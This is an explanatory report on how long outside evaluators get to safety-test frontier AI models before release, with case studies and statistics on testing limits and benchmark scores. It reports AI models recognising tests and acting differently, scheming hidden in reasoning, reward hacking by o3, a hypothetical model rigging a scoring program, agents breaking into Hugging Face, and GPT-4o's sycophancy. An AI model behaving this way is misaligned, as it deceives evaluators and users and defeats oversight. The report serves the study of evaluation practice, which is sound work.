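| Level | Model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards | Mostly minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

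They consider AL2 well within developers' reach today. They based the proposed levels on public information and their own reading of what European rules mean by "appropriate" access, and nobody has adopted the levels as a standard. The account of AL1 is also a little inconsistent, because it gives evaluators the full 20 days but describes them as having too little time to repeat tests or design their own.

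More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. If a model would answer "yes" to a certain question once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who can only ask and read the answers needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a "yes", while one with access to log-probabilities can read the probability from a single reply. This method works well for short answers but much less well for a break-in that takes hundreds of steps. But detailed records of the training data are of little use to a team that has no time to read them. Some faults, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off), are very hard to find from outside, however much time the evaluator has.

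### Where the 20 days come from

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). Under Appendix 3.4, developers that sign it must give evaluation teams enough time "to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. The time needed depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The systemic risks the Code specifies are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Appendix 3.4 covers the developer's own testers, and Appendix 3.5 extends it to outside evaluators.

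Charnock and colleagues treat the 20 days as a minimum requirement, but the appendix only requires developers to give enough time, and uses 20 days as an example of what is usually enough. A developer could argue that a familiar test for a familiar risk needs only ten days. Enforcement aside, nothing in the appendix plainly contradicts that argument, though the developer would have to explain why its case differs from "most".

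The code also lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when it looks for qualified evaluators early and finds none, in which case it must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. (The code mentions 20 business days here too, but as an example of how long a public call for evaluators might stay open, not how long testing should last.) The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. For this, the developer must foresee no materially different danger, and there must be no known difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.

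AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations backed by the AI Evaluator Forum, gives the same number. It describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems", according to the blogger miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. This wording leaves room for shorter tests of minor updates. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard also requires evaluators to have enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and the freedom to choose the scope and methods and to present the results.

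### How long evaluators have had

The table lists testing windows that developers or evaluators have made public. Most entries come from miclchen, who had Claude Opus 4.6 search system cards and evaluators' reports, then spot-checked and corrected the results. Exact figures are best checked against the original system card or report. At least one attribution looks wrong, since the compilation credits a sentence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Stein et al." when it appears word for word in Charnock and colleagues' paper. The Claude Sonnet 4 entry also comes from that paper, and the Mythos 5.1 entry comes from Ticong's report on Anthropic and the British testers. The last column shows the number of weekdays, including public holidays, calculated from the dates or durations given.

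| Model and release | Evaluator | Documented window | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about seven months before launch | Not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | External testing groups | "A number of weeks" | Not stated |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts | About two and a half months before launch, inferred | Not stated for any one person |
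| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September | 9 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | About 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week | About 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | About 11 to 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | External evaluators | One week | About 5 |
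| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing; first checkpoint four weeks before release | About 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access from seven days before launch | At most 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | About 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of attacks on the model | About 5 |
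| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | About 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April, two checkpoints | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None before release | 0 |

None of the windows with a known number of working days reaches 20, though GPT-5's comes closest. METR received its first checkpoint of the model on Thursday 10 July, and there were 20 weekdays from then until the day before the release on 7 August. But the testing took three weeks, and it is unclear whether METR still had access at the end. A developer could accurately describe the same evaluation as four weeks of access or as 15 days of work.

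Similar differences appear throughout the table. OpenAI and METR may be describing the same period for o3, if OpenAI's 15 days were working days. The experts who tested GPT-4o saw various snapshots between early March and late June, which was more than a month after launch, and OpenAI doesn't say in the system card how long any one of them worked. Evaluators with a week of access also don't necessarily get a week of testing. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch, had less time than that to test it, and gave no formal assessment.

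The table doesn't show how long outside testers typically get, because many models had testers whose windows nobody has published, and those may have been longer or shorter. It also shows no steady decline, since METR had more time with o3 and GPT-5 than with o1-preview or GPT-4.5. The British institute's window for Claude fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, but that compares only two releases.

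### What 600 clean runs can rule out

Some of the value of extra days is a matter of arithmetic. An evaluator runs a model n times, each run independent of the others, and sees no failure, meaning no case of whatever dangerous behaviour the test is looking for. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would turn up only 5% of the time:

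(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and from the fact that ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p when p is small.

At 200 runs a day, three days of testing give 600 runs and a bound of 0.5%, while 20 days give 4,000 runs and a bound of 0.075%. If customers then use the model a million times, the three-day result is compatible with up to 5,000 failures and the 20-day result with up to 750, though the true number could be zero in both cases.

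This comparison makes the short window look better than it is, because it assumes that testing starts on the first morning. If setup takes two days, the three-day team has one day left and a bound of 1.5%, or 15,000 failures in a million. The 20-day team has 18 days left, and its bound rises only slightly, to 0.083%.

Even 20 days are not enough to catch rare behaviour reliably. The misconduct Anthropic found, for example, made up less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, an evaluator would have about a 6% chance of seeing at least one case in 600 runs and a 33% chance in 4,000. Bounding the failure rate at ten in a million uses would require 300,000 runs without a failure, which would take 1,500 days at 200 runs a day. No realistic testing period before release is long enough to rule out failures this rare by counting clean runs. A stronger argument for 20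 days is that they give the team time to build tests that make failures more likely to appear.

The bound also holds only if the runs are independent, but evaluators often repeat a limited set of tasks. If 4,000 runs consist of 40 tasks with 100 attempts at each, attempts at the same task will tend to have similar results. Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 100 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 4,000 runs provide about as much information as 367 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.8%. This is higher than the bound from the three-day evaluation with 600 different tasks. A team therefore gains much more from spending extra weeks writing new tasks than repeating old ones.

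It matters too who reads the results. If an automated grader misses half the failures, the bound doubles.

More runs do not help if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it, since the bound then describes only its behaviour under observation. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning of the model o3. When they removed passages in which o3 considered whether it was being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. If the failure rate rose in real use by the same proportion as when the passages were removed, the 20-day bound of 750 failures in a million would become about 1,375. This is only an illustration, since the ratio could be much larger for another model, and a model that always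 recognised tests could pass any number of them.

Evaluators can't rely on discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, because a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. An outside evaluator with black-box access could detect at most the 0.8%.

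Misuse needs a different calculation, because the 3/n rule gives an average over uses that resemble the tests, while an attacker looks for one prompt that gets past the filters and then sends it repeatedly.

### What evaluators said in July 2026

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also complained about the cost of good tests and about shared, capped connections, which make a short testing window worse. If five teams equally share a connection that allows 200 runs a day, each gets 40. In twenty days, each team can do 800 runs, which a team with the connection to itself could do in four days.

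The cost is highest where the old tests have become too easy. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. One AI company dismissed the concern, telling Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet, which means testing a dangerous ability on other people's computers.

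Most of the testers are unnamed, and evaluators have an interest in asking for more time and money. The published testing windows confirm that a week or less is common, but there are too few to show that windows had recently shrunk across the industry, and only the one for Mythos 5.1 dates from after April.

### Whether days are the right measure

Developers can answer that the number of days is a poor measure of a test's depth. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) gives some support for this. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This was an embedded assessment, in which an outsider gets roughly the same access as an employee. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating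 how its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. They were on site but could not query the model involved, which limited what they could establish. A three-week test with an employee's access may well be more useful than a two-month test through a capped connection.

Automation can also shorten the work. The Frontier Model Forum says developers can finish mostly automated comparisons with older models within days. It says tests of specific dangerous skills can take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings are worrying. Those figures come from the industry and describe developers' own teams, which don't have to negotiate access or learn an unfamiliar system. The forum also suggests that developers could run full attack simulations periodically instead of for every model.

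Machines are better at running tests than at judging the results. The investigators at OpenAI had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Anthropic's automated tests failed to detect severe misalignment in a checkpoint called "Hacker-Opus", although it had a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Automation might cut the main runs in the schedule above to one day, but people would still need most of the days scheduled for adapting tests and reading transcripts.

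Testing earlier checkpoints is probably the best way to gain evaluation time without delaying a release, since evaluators can work while training continues. It can also reveal behavior that a test of only the final version might miss. During one phase of o3's training, the share of cases in which the model said it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another aim, can also increase during training and then stop being visible as the model learns to phrase its reasoning innocently.

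The drawback of testing early is that the developer keeps changing the model, and Charnock and colleagues warn that it may change a great deal even within a 20-day window. METR, for example, spent its week with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint. A developer can solve part of the problem by letting the evaluator do the slow work of building and adapting tests on an early version, then repeat the most important tests on the final one. The repeat tests still take some days at the end, and a developer running late will be tempted to use those days for something else. If the results differ, the evaluator also needs time to find out why.

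A short test is easiest to justify for a small update. If a developer has only corrected a model's formatting, four weeks of attempted break-ins would mostly repeat known results. Deciding what counts as small is harder, because ten small gains can add up to a large one. The Code of Practice partly guards against this. The older model in the comparison must either have been through the full risk assessment itself or have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, so a developer can't exempt each update by comparing it with the last exempted one. A flagship model that the developer advertises as much better than its predecessor will also seldom meet the condition on benchmark scores, and flagships account for most of the short windows in the table.

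## Releases that were tested in a hurry

Companies rarely publish how long they tested a model, so outsiders usually have to look for other signs of rushed testing. Five such signs appear in public documents, mostly in system cards, though each can also have a harmless explanation.

| Sign | Where to look | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The safety report is late or missing | The report's date against the launch date | The company had finished the tests but not the writing |
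| The tested version differs from the released one | Notes on checkpoints in system cards and evaluators' reports | The later changes were too small to matter |
| Staff opinion has replaced a saturated test | The reasons given for ruling a danger out | Nobody has built a harder test yet |
| An outside evaluator gives no conclusion | The evaluator's own statement | The question is hard, and more time might not settle it |
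| Questions remain open at launch | Sections on limitations, promises of later reports | Some questions stay open however long the tests last |

Anyone can compare a report's date with a launch date. Spotting the other signs depends more on the company's honesty. For example, outsiders seldom learn that staff opinion decided a borderline case unless the company tells them.

### GPT-4o's single week

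GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to use its new tests for catastrophic risks. A Washington Post investigation found that testers had fitted these tests into one week to meet a launch date chosen by OpenAI's leaders. Three unnamed people told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.

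OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. It had held back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed".

The team had expected the problem. It rehearsed the tests so that it could start as soon as the model was ready, and it arranged for human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback was sensible because a bad result would no longer have delayed the launch, so people had less reason to explain one away. But it could only help with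 dangers that a week of testing could reveal. The team had also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leaders, that the group would have little time to study them.

GPT-4o also received testing outside that week. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had been trying the model since March. The card came out on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch.

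Even the dismayed employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, so the story is poor evidence that more time would have changed the decision. They objected to fitting the tests around a release date that had already been set. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

### The Financial Times report on o3

According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its models. They said the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. OpenAI was about to release its o3 model at the time.

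The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays more details. GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing. OpenAI had promised specialised tests, which involve fine-tuning a model on custom data, to see whether its models could help with misuse such as making biological weapons. It had run these tests only on older, less capable models. It had also tested checkpoints instead of final versions, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

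OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR had about three weeks with o3, one of the longer testing periods on record, so "just days" doesn't describe every tester's access. The contrast with GPT-4 may also be smaller than it looks, since the six months appear to cover all of that model's testing, while the days cover only the time particular groups had. The complaint about fine-tuning is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on the length of testing. A model that does badly on a biology task may do much better after further training on the right data, and a test without that training can't measure the improvement.

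METR said it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It expected that more effort to draw out the model's abilities would produce higher scores, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported. METR still caught the model reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score, in about 1–2% of cases, according to The Decoder.

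OpenAI released o3 after its Safety Advisory Group found that the model didn't reach the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If OpenAI's own tests also underestimated what o3 could do, that finding is less reliable. METR's results can't show whether the finding was wrong, because the advisory group relied on OpenAI's tests, not METR's.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card

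Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said that it led rival models on benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared this with three sets of promises Google had made. Google agreed at the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports on its major new models. It accepted a similar G7 code of conduct later that year, and in Seoul in May 2024 it also promised to explain what part outsiders such as governments played in its testing.

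Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental" and that the model card would come with the production version. But as TIME pointed out, Google had by then given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

The first card appeared 22 days after the release and contained only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with results from specific evaluations. The document concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. It mentioned outside testers without naming them.

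In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promises. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that Google replied that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had rigorously checked Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google also told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release. The institute's findings could still have led Google to change or withdraw the model, but they came too late to affect the decision to release it.

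It is less clear that Google broke its pledges, because the passages that Fortune and TIME quote set no deadline for publication. The letter asked Google to commit to a timetable, count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and name the outside testers and their testing dates.

During the 34-day delay, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model thoroughly and was slow to write up the results, or had barely tested it. Any business that adopted the model in that time had to trust that Google had tested it properly. The delay doesn't show that Google tested the model badly, and the published results were fairly reassuring, so it probably wasn't hiding an alarming one.

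### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o four days after users started to receive it. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

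The problem began in training, where OpenAI refines its models by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

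The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. It generally did well on offline evaluations, in which a model answers fixed sets of questions. The safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update.

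Some of the experienced staff who try out each new model by hand said that the update "felt" slightly off. They couldn't say exactly why. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed this unease against good scores and a successful user trial, and launched the update because users had liked it. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

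OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see a problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 10,000 of them (an invented rate) had asked for advice in a personal crisis while the update was live, 50,000 people would have done so.

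A longer trial of the same kind would probably not have helped. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on what people liked, so the trial was poorly suited to catching faults caused by that training. If 55% of 1,000 trial users had preferred the new version, the margin of error would have been about three percentage points. With 100,000 users it would have shrunk to about 0.3 points, and OpenAI would have been more confident in a misleading result.

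OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline and may not have rushed the update. Commercial pressure can affect a release without shortening the tests if a company gives customers' approval more weight than a warning from its staff.

Afterwards OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It hadn't announced this update because it expected the changes to be minor. It also writes system cards only for big launches, so ChatGPT users had no document in which to look for the five signs of hurried testing.

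### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. In a section of the system card on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software testing it, analyse the results and fix problems. A model with bad aims could exploit such work, for instance by changing a scoring program so that success at a dangerous task counted as a failure. Anthropic also described the more ordinary danger that hurried staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

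Anthropic judged the risk low because it believes its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The lack of evidence is slightly less reassuring if some of the results came through software the model had helped repair. But the UK AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests over three working days, also found no attempts to sabotage safety research. The institute warned that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. Given two conversations, one of them a test, Opus 4.6 could pick out the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing.

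Anthropic also had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold in its safety framework, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The company's automated tests could no longer rule this out. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have shown that the model was below the threshold, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. On another task, the model used experimental tools to make a piece of code run 427 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold improvement would take a human expert about 40 hours.

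Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the model's tools. The card gives the result as 0 out of 16, but at first 11 said this was unlikely, 3 said it was likely and 2 said it was already possible. Several of the five who thought it likely or already possible had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five, and each either turned out to have had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection.

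Checking surprising answers is reasonable, but Anthropic does not describe a similar check of the other 11, and rechecking only the people who said yes can only lower the count. Even a true 0 out of 16 would be weak evidence. By the same calculation as for clean test runs, it would be compatible with up to 17% of staff thinking the opposite, even if the sample were random, which it wasn't. Anthropic had not decided in advance what result would rule out the model having reached the threshold, and the respondents work for the company that wanted to sell the model. Anthropic itself called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

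A different survey result might have delayed the release by only a few days. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to apply a security standard that Opus 4.6 already met and argue in a written report that it had reduced the risks from a model with bad aims to an acceptable level. Because the result was so uncertain, Anthropic prepared such a report anyway and published it on 10 February, five days after the launch.

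Time also affected a trial in which biologists wrote a laboratory protocol for a virus with a model's help. Those who used Opus 4.6 made 6.6 critical errors on average, against 5.6 with Opus 4.5, so the new model seemed slightly less helpful. But they had three days, while the Opus 4.5 group had four. Anthropic could rule out the danger unless the average fell below 1.8 errors, so the missing day probably didn't affect its conclusion.

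Anthropic gave Apollo Research one checkpoint of the model on 24 January and another two days later. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test, Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken a long time to develop, so Apollo gave no formal assessment and said that its work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic published this statement and released the model ten days after Apollo received the second checkpoint.

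In the British testers' scenarios, by contrast, Opus 4.6 mentioned a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from about 11% for its predecessors. The difference between the testers' results suggests that the rate depends heavily on the scenario or the checkpoint. With more time, Apollo could have tried other experiments, though they might have been just as inconclusive.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 ten weeks later, on 16 April, with a 232-page card, according to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026). For section 6.1.3 of the card, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it had decided not to release generally, to review a near-final draft of its alignment assessment. According to the review, which Natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* quotes, the draft disclosed the concerns that had received most attention inside the company, but it "was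 assembled under real time pressure", and the evidence from internal use was "thinner than for some prior releases". Anthropic broadly agreed with the review.

When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its deceptive behaviour increased more than that of earlier models. All Things How reports that Anthropic did not fully resolve this issue before the release.

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic asked the model whether the draft fairly summarised the company's internal investigations, not whether those investigations had reached the right answer. Drake Thomas of Anthropic sees value in this limited check. A model can compare a public claim with confidential material, and outsiders may more readily believe that a company reported the model's answer truthfully than that it judged a messy question without bias. Buck Shlegeris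 suggested giving the model distorted versions of the summary to see whether its verdict changed. Without such a test, a favourable verdict is hard to interpret. The remark about time pressure is more credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to agree with it.

Anthropic's case for releasing Opus 4.7 also relied on a comparison with Mythos Preview, a more capable model whose catastrophic risks Anthropic had already judged to be low. Anthropic made a similar argument for Opus 4.8 in May. Such a comparison is only as good as the earlier assessment, and *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* reports that Anthropic was no longer confident that it could reliably judge a model as strong as Mythos Preview. Anthropic could not make this argument for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, because it described the model behind them as its most capable yet.

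### Why candid companies look worse

Testing in these cases was rushed and had admitted gaps, but the cases offer little evidence that a longer test would have changed a decision to release. Such evidence is hard to get. A company that finds a fault during an extra month of testing can fix it, and the public sees only a later launch. Outsiders are also unlikely to learn what a skipped month of testing would have found unless the model does some harm and somebody traces the cause.

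Much of the evidence also comes from the developers. OpenAI published the account of its own mistake, and Anthropic published the survey's first answers, Apollo's statement and the remark about time pressure. By contrast, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no safety report by the end of August, according to TIME, so readers had no report to check for saturated tests or unanswered questions.

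Suppose one company rushes two of its ten releases and admits both, while another rushes six and admits none. The public record then shows only the two rushed releases from the more careful company. Customers who switch to its rival in response will get models with worse testing, and the careful company will have a reason not to admit the next rushed release.

Leaks only partly correct this. The reports on GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.2 relied on unnamed people, who may be unhappier than their colleagues. Reporters probably also have more sources at a large company they write about every week than at a small one.

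A missing report should therefore worry a buyer more than an admitted weakness. The buyer can ask the developer who tested the model and when, as the British parliamentarians wanted to know from Google, and should also ask which version the testers had. An admitted weakness still matters, and customers who adopted Opus 4.6 at launch did so without the assessment that Apollo had been unable to give.

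## What a benchmark score does not tell a buyer

A business comparing new models will probably see their benchmark scores first, and the leading models may be less than a point apart. A lead that small can come from the choice of tasks, the way the developer ran the test, or answers that leaked into the training data. It is very weak evidence of which model would do the business's own work better.

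### How a headline score is made

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a fix. A program then runs hidden tests, and the model earns credit only if its fix passes all of them. The score is the percentage of problems solved.

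Whoever runs a benchmark decides what instructions and tools the model gets, how many attempts it may make, and how much reasoning it does before answering (its effort setting). The table shows how much these choices can affect a score. The last row is an invented example, and the others come from the Opus 4.6 system card, which describes Anthropic's test conditions in unusual detail.

| Choice | Test and model | Result |
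|---|---|---|
| Instructions | SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 | 80.8% normally, 81.4% when told to use more tools and write its own tests |
| Scaffold | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.2-Codex | 57.5% with the Terminus-2 scaffold, 64.7% with OpenAI's own |
| Effort | Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.6 | 55.1% at low effort, 61.1% at medium, 65.4% at maximum |
| Effort | MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.6 | 62.7% at high effort, 59.5% at maximum |
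| Attempts | A task the model solves in 10% of tries | 10% with one attempt, 96% with thirty |

The scaffold made a large difference to GPT-5.2's score on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. Anthropic's summary table lists Opus 4.6 at 65.4% and GPT-5.2 at 64.7%, but GPT-5.2 got that score with OpenAI's own scaffold. With the scaffold that Opus used, it scored 57.5%. The higher figure is more relevant to a firm that will run GPT-5.2 inside OpenAI's coding product, while a firm that builds its own scaffold may get something closer to the lower one.

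The choice of effort setting made Anthropic's model look worse on MCP-Atlas, a test of using outside tools. Anthropic's table reports the model's score at maximum effort, which is slightly below GPT-5.2's 60.6%. The model did better at high effort, but that score appears only in a footnote.

Running a model at higher effort also costs more and takes longer. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.6 wrote 40% less text at low effort than at maximum, and developers charge by the amount of text. A company that chooses the low setting to save money gets a model that scored 55% on the benchmark instead of 65%.

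The number of attempts matters most when a test measures danger. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but it had 30 attempts at each exercise, as an attacker might have. A business whose staff will use the first answer needs the success rate for a single attempt.

A model's score can change when a tester changes which answer formats it accepts, even if the model stays the same. The Decoder reported that Meta's Llama 4 models gained points when the ranking company Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A".

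### A lead of 0.8 points

On SWE-bench Verified, the Opus 4.6 card gives 80.8% for Opus and 80.0% for GPT-5.2. The gap amounts to four problems out of 500. A different 500 problems of the same kind would have produced slightly different scores, and the standard error measures how large that variation typically is. For a score p on n problems, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8 points. If each model had faced its own random set of problems, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 2.5 points, and a gap would have to reach roughly five points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The card therefore doesn't establish that Opus 4.6 is the better coder. It also gives the older Opus 4.5 a score of 80.9%, and nobody should conclude from this that the new model is worse.

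Anthropic averaged the Opus score over 25 runs, which reduces the random variation between runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Suppose a model always solves 350 of the 500 problems, never solves 50, and solves the other 100 half the time, for an average of 80%. The standard error is 1.8 points with one run and falls only to 1.5 with 25, because every run uses the same problems. The 25-run average is precise to within a few tenths of a point for those problems, but a buyer wants to know how the model would do on others.

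A paired comparison would help more. Both models took the same test, so only the problems that one solved and the other failed give information about which is better. The standard error of the gap is roughly the square root of the number of those problems, divided by the number of problems on the test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2%, which is 23 problems behind Opus 4.6. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, even that gap is too small to show which model is better. But suppose Opus solved 43 problems that Gemini failed, and Gemini solved 20 that Opus failed. The standard error would be √63/500, or 1.6 points, and a lead of 4.6 points would be quite convincing.

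A lead of four problems is too small to show that Opus is better than GPT-5.2, even in a paired comparison, which matches the models' results problem by problem. If the two had disagreed on only four problems and Opus had solved them all, chance would still produce a result that one-sided one time in eight. A paired comparison also requires each model's result on every problem, which a buyer can't recover from a table of averages.

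### Leaked answers

A model can also score well because its training data included the answers. The problems and solutions in SWE-bench Verified come from public code, and developers train their models on much of the same material.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for such leaks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

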